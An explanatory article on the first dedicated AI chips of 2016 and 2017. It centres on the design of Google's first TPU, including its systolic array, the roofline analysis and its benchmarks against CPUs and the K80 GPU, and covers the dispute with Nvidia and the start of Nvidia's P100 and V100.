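# The first dedicated AI chips, 2016 to 2017: tensor processing units, neuromorphic chips and their effect on the pace of AI

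## Why neural networks came to have chips of their own

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that does the arithmetic of neural networks much faster or more cheaply than a general-purpose processor can. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples, and speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use them. Until the mid-2010s, engineers ran them almost entirely on chips made for other purposes. In 2016 and 2017, Google, Nvidia, Intel, several phone makers and a group of start-ups announced hardware designed for this job, while IBM and Intel promoted a more unusual kind of chip whose circuits imitate nerve cells exchanging brief pulses.

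Every chip trades off flexibility against efficiency. The CPU (central processing unit), a computer's main processor, runs any program on a few powerful cores. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has many simpler cores that do the same calculation on different data at once, which suits image processing and many other tasks, but not every program. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is built for one application, and its circuits cannot be changed after manufacture. The FPGA (field-programmable gate array) falls between the GPU and the ASIC. It is a grid of logic blocks whose connections software can reconfigure at any time. In the conference paper *Parallel Neural Hardware*, Rückert and Merényi (2012) rate FPGAs as slower, larger and less power-efficient than ASICs, but an engineer can try out a new FPGA design without waiting for a factory. Hwang (2018) points out in *Computational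 Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that ASICs also cost so much to design that they are economical only in large numbers. An ASIC therefore makes sense only for a calculation that is both common and unlikely to change.

### Multiplying and adding

Neural networks have such a calculation at their core. A network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. Let the inputs be 2, 1 and 3, and let each row of the matrix below hold the weights of one neuron:

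$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -1 & 2\\ 1 & 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The function replaces the negative value with 0, so the layer passes on 6 and 0. This calculation takes six multiply-accumulate steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers count each step as two operations. If a second example arrives at the same time, its inputs form a second column, and the calculation becomes a matrix multiplication. It then takes twelve steps but still uses only six weights. In general, a layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs needs *m* × *n* × *B* steps for a batch of *B* examples. Layers that process images or speech arrange their weights differently, but they also compute weighted sums.

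Training a network means finding its weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. The backward pass also consists of matrix multiplications, roughly two for each one in the forward pass. Inference means using the trained network on new inputs, and it needs only the forward pass. According to *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, an article about Google's first neural-network chip, training takes days and one inference takes milliseconds. But inference happens far more often, usually while someone is waiting for the result. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, put Facebook's predictions at 3 × 10^14 a day.

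### Fewer bits per number

The size of a multiplying circuit depends on the number format. An 8-bit integer can take 256 evenly spaced values. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits holding the digits and others an exponent, so one format covers both very large and very small values. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. According to *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), a multiplier for the standard 32-bit floating-point format needs 576 adders, the small circuits it is built from, and one for the standard 16-bit format needs 121. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, uses fewer bits for the digits and more for the exponent, so its multiplier needs only 64.

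Switching from floating-point numbers to integers saves even more on addition than on multiplication. To add two floating-point numbers, a circuit has to shift one until their exponents match, then return the result to standard form. Integer addition skips both steps. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Google's 2017 paper on the same chip by Jouppi, Young and colleagues, cites figures from a 2016 talk by William Dally of Nvidia. An 8-bit integer multiplication can use 6 times less energy and chip area than a 16-bit floating-point one. For addition, the advantage is 13 times in energy and 38 times in area. A working chip will probably not get the full 38-fold saving, because a running total of 8-bit products soon outgrows 8 bits. Google's chip kept its totals in 32 bits.

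Quantisation converts the numbers in a trained network to integers. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, engineers can multiply each by 127 and round to the nearest whole number. A weight of 0.503 becomes 64, which stands for 0.504, and errors of that size usually do no harm in inference. Training is more sensitive to rounding because it proceeds by tiny corrections. If a correction adds 0.001 to that weight, the nearest 8-bit value is still 64, so the correction is lost. Researchers in Berkeley met this problem in the 1990s with SPERT-II, a workstation add-on for speech recognition. They found even 16-bit integers too coarse for training, so they used two 16-bit words per value, which doubled the training time. As late as 2017, Jouppi and colleagues wrote that virtually all training used floating point.

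### The cost of fetching a number

In a large neural network, arithmetic may use less energy than fetching the weights. The weights are stored in DRAM, the cheap bulk memory on separate chips, and have to travel to the processor. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that a 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and that reading a single bit from DRAM takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as calculating with it. These are rough values for recent chips, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

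*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) concludes that memory accesses set a minimum energy per operation, so a better arithmetic unit saves little unless the DRAM stays mostly idle. For example, DianNao, an academic accelerator design that was never manufactured, would have used an estimated half a watt, most of it to fetch weights from DRAM. Its successor, DaDianNao, had enough on-chip memory for 36 megabytes of weights.

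Memory limits speed as well. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read or write, and operational intensity is the number of calculations it does for each byte. The roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson published in 2009, combines them:

$$\text{speed} = \min(\text{peak arithmetic rate},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{operational intensity})$$

On a graph of speed against operational intensity, the limit on speed rises and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof. The ridge point, where the slope meets the flat part, is the lowest intensity at which a program can keep all the arithmetic units busy.

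The Intel server processor in Google's comparison could do 1.3 trillion floating-point operations per second, or 0.65 trillion multiply-accumulates, and read 51 gigabytes per second from memory. If it runs a network too big for its on-chip memory, one example at a time with 32-bit weights, it has to read four bytes for each multiply-accumulate, an operational intensity of 0.25 per byte. Memory then limits it to about 13 billion multiply-accumulates per second, 2% of what its arithmetic units could do. To keep those units fully busy, it has to reach the ridge point of about 13 multiply-accumulates per byte, which requires about 50 examples to share every weight it fetches. Smaller number formats help here too, because memory can deliver four times as many 8-bit weights per second.

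Sharing weights across a batch is easy in training, where all the examples are at hand, but in a live service the first request has to wait for the others. On one of Google's networks, raising the batch size from 16 to 64 increased the Intel processor's throughput from 5,482 to 13,194 inferences per second, but also raised the 99th-percentile response time from 7.2 to 21.3 milliseconds. The amount of computation per weight also depends on the type of network. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, uses each weight many times because it applies the same small set at every position in a picture. Across the six Google networks that Jouppi and colleagues studied, at the batch sizes used on Google's own chip, the amount of computation ranged from 64 to 2,888 multiply-accumulates per byte of weights. A chip with many multipliers and little memory bandwidth could run the networks at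 the high end of that range very well but be mostly idle on those at the low end.

### The end of free speed

Neural networks did not need special chips as long as ordinary ones kept getting faster. In 1974 Robert Dennard explained why they did. Halving the width of a transistor lets four fit in the space of one. If voltage and current also halve, each transistor uses a quarter of the power, so the full chip draws no more than before. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, explains that the energy used per switching event fell by exactly enough to offset having more transistors and switching them faster.

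This rule, Dennard scaling, failed in the mid-2000s. Transistors kept shrinking, but engineers could not keep lowering the voltage and current without making chips unreliable. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that the cost of a function then fell faster than the power it used, so a chip at a given price drew more and more electricity. From 2004 manufacturers turned to putting several cores on a chip instead of making a single core ever faster. Gene Amdahl had described a limit to this approach in 1967. If an eighth of a task has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the whole task run more than eight times as fast.

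Transistor counts were also falling behind Moore's law, which predicts a doubling every year or two. Intel's Xeon E5 went from 2.3 billion transistors in 2010 to 7.2 billion in 2016, short of the prediction by a factor of 2.5. The time CPU performance took to double rose from 1.5 years to 2 and then to about 20, according to *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* reaches much the same figure from the speed of single cores, and adds that the throughput of whole chips levelled off a few years later. It concludes that only specialised designs could still bring large improvements. Neural networks suited such designs unusually well, because nearly all the steps of a matrix multiplication can run in parallel, so Amdahl's law does little to limit the speedup.

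### The chips of the 1990s

People had tried specialised neural chips before. An article on the 1990s in the blog Computer Architecture Today lists products and prototypes from Intel, Siemens, Philips, IBM, the American firm Adaptive Solutions and many others. These shared many features with the chips of 2016, including grids of small multipliers and low-precision numbers. They also worked as promised. LeCun, who joined Bell Laboratories in 1988, describes a chip called ANNA that stored weights with 6-bit accuracy and the values passing between layers with only 3 bits. It ran a network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, about 500 times faster than the best workstations, and read handwritten zip codes about as accurately. ANNA came close to commercial use on envelopes and bank cheques, but its developers dropped it for software on ordinary signal processors.

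The usual explanation is that general-purpose chips caught up. Rückert and Merényi write that the small teams behind neural chips had access only to manufacturing technology a generation or two old, and could not match the prices of mass production. SPERT-II did inference 25 times faster than a workstation of its day. By a rough calculation, with processor speed doubling every 1.5 years, ordinary machines would close that gap in about seven years, and building the chip had already taken some of that time. If speed doubled only once every 20 years, the same lead would last more than 90 years.

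By this reckoning, ANNA's 500-fold speed advantage should have lasted 13 years, so faster CPUs cannot be the only reason such chips failed. LeCun points out that within two years FPGAs could run such networks at the same speed by using unconventional number formats, and that the performance of the complete system mattered more than the raw speed of one part. He also blames the failures of the period on inflexible designs and on chips for types of network that had no proven use. The chips were also hard to program. The SPERT-II group began with a custom processor but gave it up because writing software for it was next to impossible, according to *Accelerating AI* (McLellan, 2018), a report of a talk by one of its designers. The group then attached its arithmetic unit to a standard processor design, for which compilers already existed. *Special-purpose digital hardware for neural networks*,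 a survey from 1996, found a general move towards more flexible machines. By then researchers were losing interest in neural networks, and the market that might have paid for a second and third generation of chips did not appear.

### GPUs, and a reason to go further

GPUs had none of these handicaps. Demand for better computer graphics had already paid for their development, shops sold them cheaply, and CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, opened them to other uses. In 2012 Rückert and Merényi counted more than 1,000 cores on the largest GPUs, but warned that programmers had to restructure their algorithms considerably and struggled to supply the cores with data fast enough. Late that year Alex Krizhevsky, of Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, used GPUs to train a large convolutional network on 1.3 million labelled images. In the ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at the object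 in each picture. The network, later known as AlexNet, missed the right answer in 16% of cases, compared with about 25% for the best earlier program. The group released its code, and within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks.

It is debatable how much of this was due to the hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that deep networks took about three decades to win acceptance largely because the dominant processors, CPUs, were badly suited to matrix multiplication. LeCun lists GPUs as one of four causes, along with better methods, larger datasets and free software. The order of events supports LeCun's account, since researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and elsewhere had run convolutional networks on GPUs before 2012 without a comparable effect. Still, the workstations of the 1990s typically performed 10 million floating-point operations per second,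 while a GPU of the early 2010s performed about a trillion. A network of AlexNet's size would not have been feasible without that 100,000-fold increase.

The success of GPUs in research was not enough to justify designing an ASIC, because research needs flexibility and a laboratory buys only dozens or hundreds of chips, too few to spread the design cost over. The case for an ASIC grew stronger when companies put neural networks into products. By 2009, groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM had used deep networks to cut speech recognition errors substantially, and within 18 months the new systems were in use on Android phones. Every spoken query then required another pass through a network, so computing costs grew with the number of users. In 2013 Google projected that three minutes of voice search a day from each user would double the load on its data centres, and it began work on its own chip.

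## Google's first TPU: a chip for running trained networks

Google's engineers first discussed special hardware for the company's data centres in 2006 and decided against it, because the few programs that could have used it could run on spare capacity that Google had already paid for. That reasoning no longer held in 2013, when voice search was projected to double demand, which was more than spare capacity could absorb. The projection was rough, and *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024) quotes one of those involved on the "back-of-the-napkin math" behind it. The conference slides for *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) put the need higher, at two to three times Google's whole fleet of servers if these had only CPUs. According to *Revealed* (The Register, 2017), Google had about 15 large sites, and at an assumed $1 billion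 each, a second set of sites would have cost $15 billion.

Google decided to keep buying GPUs for training and to design its own chip for inference, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of GPUs. The team began with FPGAs but gave them up because they could not match the performance of the GPUs of the time. An ASIC usually takes several years to develop, but the tensor processing unit, or TPU (a tensor is an array of numbers, such as a matrix), went from first design to service in Google's data centres in 15 months, arriving in 2015. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) quotes Norman Jouppi, who led the project, as saying that the work was hectic and that he was still hiring the team while it built the chip. The first version from the factory needed no corrections, and within 22 days of the first tests it was running Google's applications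 at full speed.

To save time, the team put the TPU on a card that fits into a server's hard-disk slot and connects through PCIe, the standard link for add-on cards, so that Google could install it in the servers it already had. The server's CPU sends the TPU every instruction, so the team did not have to design circuits to fetch them. The team also left out many power-saving features and any means of skipping multiplications by zero.

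Google kept the chip secret until 18 May 2016. Jouppi (2016) announced it in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, claiming a roughly tenfold gain in performance per watt, which he equated with seven years of progress. He also mentioned that the Go program AlphaGo had used TPUs. Outsiders learned how the chip worked only on 5 April 2017, when Google released the paper by Jouppi and colleagues. In a blog post the same day, *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*, Jouppi (2017) gave the figures most people remember: 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary GPUs and CPUs, and 30 to 80 times better in operations per watt. Both ranges depend heavily on the choice of comparison.

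### One multiplication, step by step

Programmers write networks for the TPU in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and a driver on the server translates them into the chip's instructions. The chip has about a dozen instructions, and the five main ones read inputs from the server, read weights, multiply, apply the activation function (the simple function at the end of each neuron), and write results back. One multiply instruction is 12 bytes long and can occupy the chip for thousands of clock cycles, so even a slow connection can supply instructions fast enough.

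To run a layer with 256 inputs and 256 neurons on a batch of 200 examples, the TPU copies the inputs from the server's memory into its unified buffer, a 24 MiB store on the chip (one MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). It also fetches the layer's 65,536 one-byte weights from the weight memory, which is 8 GiB of DRAM on the card. These weights make up one tile, a block of 256 by 256, and up to four tiles can queue on the chip. The tile then moves into the matrix unit, a grid of 256 × 256 cells that each store one weight and do one multiply-accumulate per cycle. Loading a tile takes 256 cycles, but the grid has room for a second one, so the next weights can load while the current ones are in use.

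Now the inputs stream through the grid, one example per cycle, and 256 sums per example go into the accumulators below. If a layer has 512 inputs, each group of 256 neurons needs two tiles, and the accumulators add the second set of sums to the first. The finished sums pass through the activation unit and return to the unified buffer as inputs for the next layer. The TPU runs most networks this way from the first layer to the last before sending results to the server.

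The grid is a systolic array, a design from around 1980 in which each cell passes data to its neighbours at every tick of the clock. It is named after the way the heart pumps blood. The array's main purpose is to save energy. Reading a large on-chip memory such as the unified buffer takes much more energy than the arithmetic itself. The array avoids most of these reads because the chip reads each input once and then 256 cells use it in turn.

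For example, the three-input layer from the previous section, with inputs 2, 1 and 3, needs three rows of cells, one for each input, and two columns, one for each neuron. The first column holds the weights 0.5, −1 and 2, and the second holds 1, 0 and −1. Inputs enter from the left, each row starting one tick after the row above. Every cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the sum arriving from above, and passes the new sum down and the input to the right.

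| Tick | First neuron's column | Second neuron's column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | |
| 2 | 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 0 + 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 + 1 × 0 = 2 |
| 4 | | 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1 |

The sums 6 and −1 leave the bottom of the grid one tick apart. Another example can follow one tick behind, using each cell as soon as it is free. In the TPU's much larger grid, the calculation moves as a diagonal wave from the top left to the bottom right. Once the grid is full, 256 finished sums come out at every tick.

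This process is so regular that it needs very little control circuitry. The unified buffer takes up almost a third of the chip and the matrix unit a quarter, while the control circuits take up only 2%, far less than in a CPU or GPU.

### The speed the design allows

Each of the 65,536 cells does one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per cycle, and the clock runs at 700 million cycles per second. The peak speed is therefore

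$$65{,}536 \times 2 \times 700 \times 10^{6} \approx 92 \times 10^{12}$$

operations per second, or 92 TOPS (trillions of operations per second). This holds for 8-bit numbers. If either the weights or the inputs have 16 bits, the array runs at half speed, and if both do, at a quarter.

The weight memory is slow by comparison. It delivers 34 gigabytes per second, less than the Intel CPU's. Dividing the peak number of multiply-accumulates by this bandwidth gives the ridge point, beyond which the array can be fully busy:

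$$\frac{65{,}536 \times 700 \times 10^{6}}{34 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1{,}350 \text{ multiply-accumulates per byte}$$

The same figure for the CPU is 13. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every input, each one-byte weight is used in one multiply-accumulate per example, so keeping the whole array busy would take batches of 1,350 examples. The designers planned for batches of about that size, rounding 1,350 up to 2,048. They then doubled that to give each column of the grid 4,096 accumulators, so that one half can fill while the other empties.

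The network that Jouppi and colleagues call MLP0 has five fully connected layers, 20 million weights and a batch size of 200. At 200 multiply-accumulates per byte and 34 billion bytes per second, the roofline model predicts 6.8 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 13.6 TOPS. Google measured 12.3 TOPS. Reading 20 million bytes of weights takes about 0.59 milliseconds, but the array could do all the multiplications for 200 examples in 0.09 milliseconds, so even under ideal conditions the array would be idle about 85% of the time.

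### Six networks, three processors

Google measured six networks in everyday use in its own services, whereas most research on chip designs relies on simulations of small test programs. The six represented 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's data centres. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks of fully connected layers, and one of these helped to rank search results. Two were LSTMs, which process a sequence such as a sentence one step at a time and carry information forward between steps. Google Translate used one of them. The other two were convolutional networks (CNNs). In July 2016, MLPs accounted for 61% of TPU use, LSTMs for 29% and CNNs for only 5%, although all nine papers on neural-network accelerators at that year's main computer-architecture conference dealt with CNNs.

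Google ran these networks on three kinds of server, all in its data centres in 2015. The first had two 18-core Intel Haswell CPUs. The second added eight Nvidia K80 GPU dies to these CPUs, and the third added four TPUs instead. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each K80 card holds two. The speed ratios below are per die and include the time the server spends exchanging data with the accelerator. The roofline limits come from the calculation above, with a ceiling of 92 TOPS.

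| Network | Batch size | Multiply-accumulates per weight byte | Roofline limit (TOPS) | Measured (TOPS) | TPU speed, CPU = 1 | TPU speed, GPU = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 8 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
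| CNN1 | 32 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 | 71.0 | 26.3 |

CNN0 comes closest to the peak, with a batch of only eight. It performs 2,888 multiply-accumulates per byte, which is 8 × 361, and a Go board has 361 points. CNN0 is therefore almost certainly the AlphaGo network, which applies the same weights at every point of the board. At the other extreme, the TPU ran LSTM1 no faster than the GPU.

The ratios range from 1 to 71, so the method of averaging matters. The TPU was 14.5 times as fast as the CPU and 13.2 times as fast as the GPU by the geometric mean, which weights all six networks equally. Weighting each network by its use at Google raises the averages to 29.2 and 15.3, which are the "15 to 30 times" of the announcement. This weighting is reasonable for Google, which knew what it wanted to run, but the table is a better guide than either average for a company with a different mix of networks.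 The GPU was only 1.1 or 1.9 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the average.

Google did not publish what its chips cost, so outsiders cannot check whether it reached its tenfold goal. Jouppi and colleagues used power as a stand-in, since it correlates with the total cost of running a server. The CPU server is rated at 504 watts, or 861 with four TPUs added. Counting all 861 watts, the TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU server and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU server. Counting only the power the accelerators added, the TPU's advantage rises to 41 to 83 times over the CPU and 25 to 29 times over the GPU. The lower value in each range uses the geometric mean and the higher one the weighted mean. The "30 to 80 times" in the blog post leaves out the host server's power, and Google had justified the project internally on the same basis. That makes sense for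 a company adding cards to servers it would run anyway. For a new installation, 17 to 34 is the more relevant range, because a TPU cannot work without a server.

The advantage also shrank when the chip was less busy. At 10% load on CNN0, the TPU still drew 88% of its full-load power, compared with 66% for the GPU and 56% for the CPU. Data-centre servers are fully busy less than 10% of the time, so the missing power-saving features made the TPU less efficient most of the time.

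### Why most of the array was idle

The matrix unit did useful work at 23% of its peak rate, averaged over the six networks. It was idle for 43% of all cycles because the next weights had not arrived from memory, and for another 12% while weights moved into the grid.

In 2014 some at Google expected batches to be large enough for the TPU to reach its peak performance. One of the early applications was offline image processing, where no user waits for the result, and they assumed that interactive services would also collect larger batches. But the developers of those services cared more about fast responses than large batches, because users turn away from a service that becomes even slightly slower. The developer of MLP0 required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds.

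This limit reduced the GPU's speed far more than the TPU's. With batches of 64, the K80 processed 36,465 inferences per second on MLP0, but its 99th-percentile response time was 8.3 milliseconds. With batches of 16 it met the limit, at 6.7 milliseconds, but processed only 13,461 inferences per second, 37% of the higher rate. The TPU met the limit with batches of 200 and processed 225,000 inferences per second, 80% of the 280,000 it reached when allowed 10 milliseconds. CPUs and GPUs have many features, such as caches for recently used data and switching between many parallel threads, that raise average speed but make the timing of any single task less predictable. The TPU has none of these features and runs one program in a fixed order, so engineers can calculate in advance how long a batch will take and use almost all of the available time.

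The result depends heavily on the exact limit. Without one, the TPU would have been 7.7 times as fast as the GPU on MLP0, instead of 16.7 times. The GPU exceeded the 7-millisecond limit by only 1.3 milliseconds, and a limit of 8.3 would have cut the TPU's lead to between 6 and 8 times. Such limits could also change. The developers of LSTM1 specified 10 milliseconds in 2014, then reduced this to 7 when they moved to the TPU. Google's comparison fairly represented its own services, but the GPU would have been much more competitive for a service whose users could wait slightly longer.

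CNN1, an image-recognition network, ran slowly for other reasons. Some of its layers are too narrow to fill the grid, so about half the cells held no useful weights even when the grid was active. It also ends in four fully connected layers, which use each weight only 32 times, once for every example in the batch, so the chip spent about 35% of all cycles waiting for these layers' weights. The developers could have combined several batches for the last layers, but they had little reason to, since the TPU already ran their network 71 times as fast as the CPU.

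Jouppi and colleagues built a performance model of the chip to test alternative designs. The model's results differed from measurements by 8% on average. In the model, quadrupling the memory bandwidth tripled average performance. Quadrupling the clock rate roughly doubled the speed of the CNNs but barely changed that of the MLPs and LSTMs. Enlarging the array from 256 × 256 to 512 × 512 cells slowed the chip down slightly.

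LSTM1, which contains a 600 × 600 matrix of weights, shows why. On the 256 × 256 array, the matrix takes up nine tiles, three in each direction. Each 64 KiB tile takes about 2 microseconds to load, so all nine take 18. A 512 × 512 array needs only four tiles, but each is four times as large and takes 8 microseconds, so the total rises to 32. The extra time goes into loading padding, the unused places in the tiles. The matrix contains only 360,000 weights, while the nine small tiles have room for about 590,000 and the four large ones for more than a million. Padding also accounts for most of LSTM1's low performance in the table. It makes up 39% of the bytes that the TPU fetches for this matrix, so the real memory limit is about 4 TOPS rather than 6.5.

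The idle cells took up little space, since the whole matrix unit filled only a quarter of a die that was less than half the size of the CPU's. On MLP0 the TPU used only about an eighth of its capacity, but even so it reached 12.3 TOPS, more than four times the theoretical maximum of a K80 die as Google ran it.

### The choice of opponents

The TPU worked with 8-bit integers, while the CPU in Google's test ran almost everything in 32-bit floating point. Haswell processors can also do 8-bit arithmetic, but writing efficient code for it took so much work that Google had tried it on only one network, where it made the CPU about 3.5 times as fast. This is more than the doubling of peak speed that 8-bit mode offers, probably because smaller weights are also quicker to fetch. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that if all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's advantage per added watt would have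 fallen from 41 to 83 times to 12 to 24 times. By the same reasoning, its advantage in speed would have been about 4 to 8 times instead of 14.5 to 29.2. A large part of the TPU's measured advantage therefore came from the number format. Better software could have given the CPU part of that gain, but Google would have had to repeat the work for each network.

The K80 had no 8-bit mode that Google could have used, so critics objected to its age instead. Justin Johnson, then a doctoral student at Stanford, pointed out that it was two generations old by April 2017, as The Register reported. Its Kepler design went back to 2009, before researchers had shown what GPUs could do for deep learning. Google also ran the K80 below its advertised speed. It turned off Boost mode, which raises the clock rate from 560 to as much as 875 megahertz, and counted each of the two dies on a card separately. Boost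 mode would have changed speed per watt little, since on LSTM1 it made the K80 1.4 times as fast but raised its power by a factor of 1.3. Counting by die matters more when comparing cards, because a K80 card contains two dies and a TPU card one. Per card, the TPU was on average about 7 times as fast as the K80, half the published figure. Counting by die does not affect the comparison per watt, which uses whole servers.

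Google defended its comparison with the K80 by saying that this was the GPU it could buy. Nvidia announced the K80 in November 2014, six months before the TPU entered service, and manufactured it in the same 28-nanometre process. Newer GPUs of the Maxwell generation had no error checking on their internal memory, and Google refused to install them because occasional faults become frequent across many thousands of chips. New GPUs also took time to reach data centres. According to *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, Amazon did not offer the K80 to cloud customers until September 2016, 22 months after its announcement, and Microsoft took 25 months. The K80 is therefore a fair stand-in for the GPUs that Google could have bought in 2015, but not for GPUs in general. Much of its weakness, above all the lack of 8-bit arithmetic, was easy to correct, and Nvidia had corrected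 it by the time Google published its paper.

### Nvidia's reply

In September 2016 NVIDIA (2016) announced the Tesla P40, a GPU for inference with a peak of 47 TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and a rated power of 250 watts. Johnson compared its specifications with the TPU's. At 92 TOPS and 75 watts, the TPU was about 1.9 times as fast and 6.5 times as energy-efficient. These were clear leads, but far smaller than the factors of 15 and 30.

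Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to Google on 10 April 2017. He agreed that data centres needed accelerators for AI, but argued that Google had compared its TPU with the wrong GPU. According to Tyson (2017), in *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*, Huang reasoned that the P40 was twice as fast as the TPU because it did inference 26 times as fast as the K80, while the TPU was only 13 times as fast. De Maesschalck (2017), in *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims*, concluded from Huang's post that the TPU was almost twice as fast as the P40. The two accounts differ because Tyson's refers to inferences completed and De Maesschalck's to peak operations per second, both of which appeared in Nvidia's comparison table.

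The division mixes results from two different tests. According to The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, Nvidia tested the P40 on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network for images, with a response limit of 10 milliseconds. But 13 is Google's geometric mean over six networks, only two of them convolutional. On those two, one of which was a descendant of GoogLeNet, the TPU was 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80. Dividing 26 by 26 instead of by 13 would make the P40 and the TPU equally fast. This comparison is still only rough, because Nvidia and Google used different software and time limits.

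The Next Platform converted Nvidia's factor of two into 560,000 GoogLeNet inferences per second for the P40 and 280,000 for the TPU. But the TPU figure is its speed on MLP0, which needs far less arithmetic per inference than GoogLeNet. On CNN1, the TPU ran about 4,700 inferences per second. Jouppi and colleagues had warned in their paper that inferences per second depend more on the network than on the chip.

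Image networks were also a curious choice for Nvidia, because they suited the TPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU*, the P40 had about ten times the TPU's memory bandwidth. This would have helped most on the MLPs and LSTMs that made up 90% of Google's use. The P40's ridge point was about 70 multiply-accumulates per byte, so with a batch of 200, memory would not have limited it on MLP0. It could in theory have reached its full 47 TOPS, while the TPU's limit was 13.6. But the P40 might not have been able to run batches of 200 within 7 milliseconds. With batches of 16, the size that the K80 could handle in that time, its limit would have been about 11 TOPS, slightly below the TPU's. Which chip was faster on Google's most important networks therefore depended on how predictably the P40 responded under a time limit. Google could not measure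 this on its own services, because it could not put the P40 into its data centres, and Nvidia had no access to Google's networks.

Google had anticipated much of the criticism in its paper and returned to it in 2018. The P40 did not exist when Google installed its TPUs, and like the Maxwell GPUs, it lacked error checking on its internal memory. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* argued that a newer GPU should be compared with a newer TPU. It said that giving the original TPU the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled its performance for another 10 watts, and that moving from a 28- to a 16-nanometre process, as Nvidia did for the P40, would have raised its performance per watt further.

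The point about dates is sound, and the lack of error checking explains why Google did not buy the P40, but it does not affect which chip was faster. The improved TPU existed only in the performance model, which predicted that faster memory would raise speed by a factor of 2.6 (geometric mean) to 3.9 (weighted mean), or by 1.9 to 3.2 once Google included the time spent exchanging data with the server. The proposal was still realistic, and Google gave its next TPU much faster memory.

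The TPU was more efficient than the P40 in every available comparison. If the P40 was twice as fast, as Nvidia claimed, the TPU did about 1.7 times as much work per watt of rated power. If the two chips were equally fast, it did 3.3 times as much, and Johnson's figures for peak speed give 6.5 times. The TPU was made on a 28-nanometre process and the P40 on a newer 16-nanometre one, which Tom's Hardware said roughly doubled performance per watt by itself. However, the P40 could also train networks, which the TPU could not.

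Whether such an advantage made it worthwhile for Google to build its own chip depended on cost. The Next Platform put the price of Nvidia's P40 at about $4,700 and that of the smaller, 75-watt P4 at $2,100, and doubted that Google could keep up with Nvidia, which released better GPUs almost every year. Ian Buck, who ran Nvidia's accelerated-computing business, argued that a given amount of performance should cost far less on a GPU than on a TPU, because Google had to pay for all of the TPU's development itself. Buck did not know the TPU's cost, and Google has never released the figures needed to settle the question. Google has, however, kept building TPUs for more than a decade, and it introduced four new TPU systems in 2026 alone. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* presented one design for training and another for inference, and Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) described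 two further versions introduced in November.

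## Nvidia's P100 and V100: matrix units inside a graphics processor

Google could design a chip for one job because it knew which networks it wanted to run. Nvidia's customers both trained and ran networks, and many used the same GPUs for weather forecasts or molecular simulations. Nvidia therefore added hardware for neural networks to its GPUs, starting with the Tesla P100 in April 2016. The Tesla V100 followed in May 2017, with units that only multiply matrices.

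### The P100 and the DGX-1

The P100 has 3,584 ordinary arithmetic units, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores. Each can do one 32-bit floating-point multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, which at 1.48 GHz gives a peak of 10.6 TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second). According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator*, a core can also do two 16-bit operations in place of one 32-bit operation. This doubles the peak to 21.2 TFLOPS, and 16-bit numbers also take up half as much memory and take half as long to transfer.

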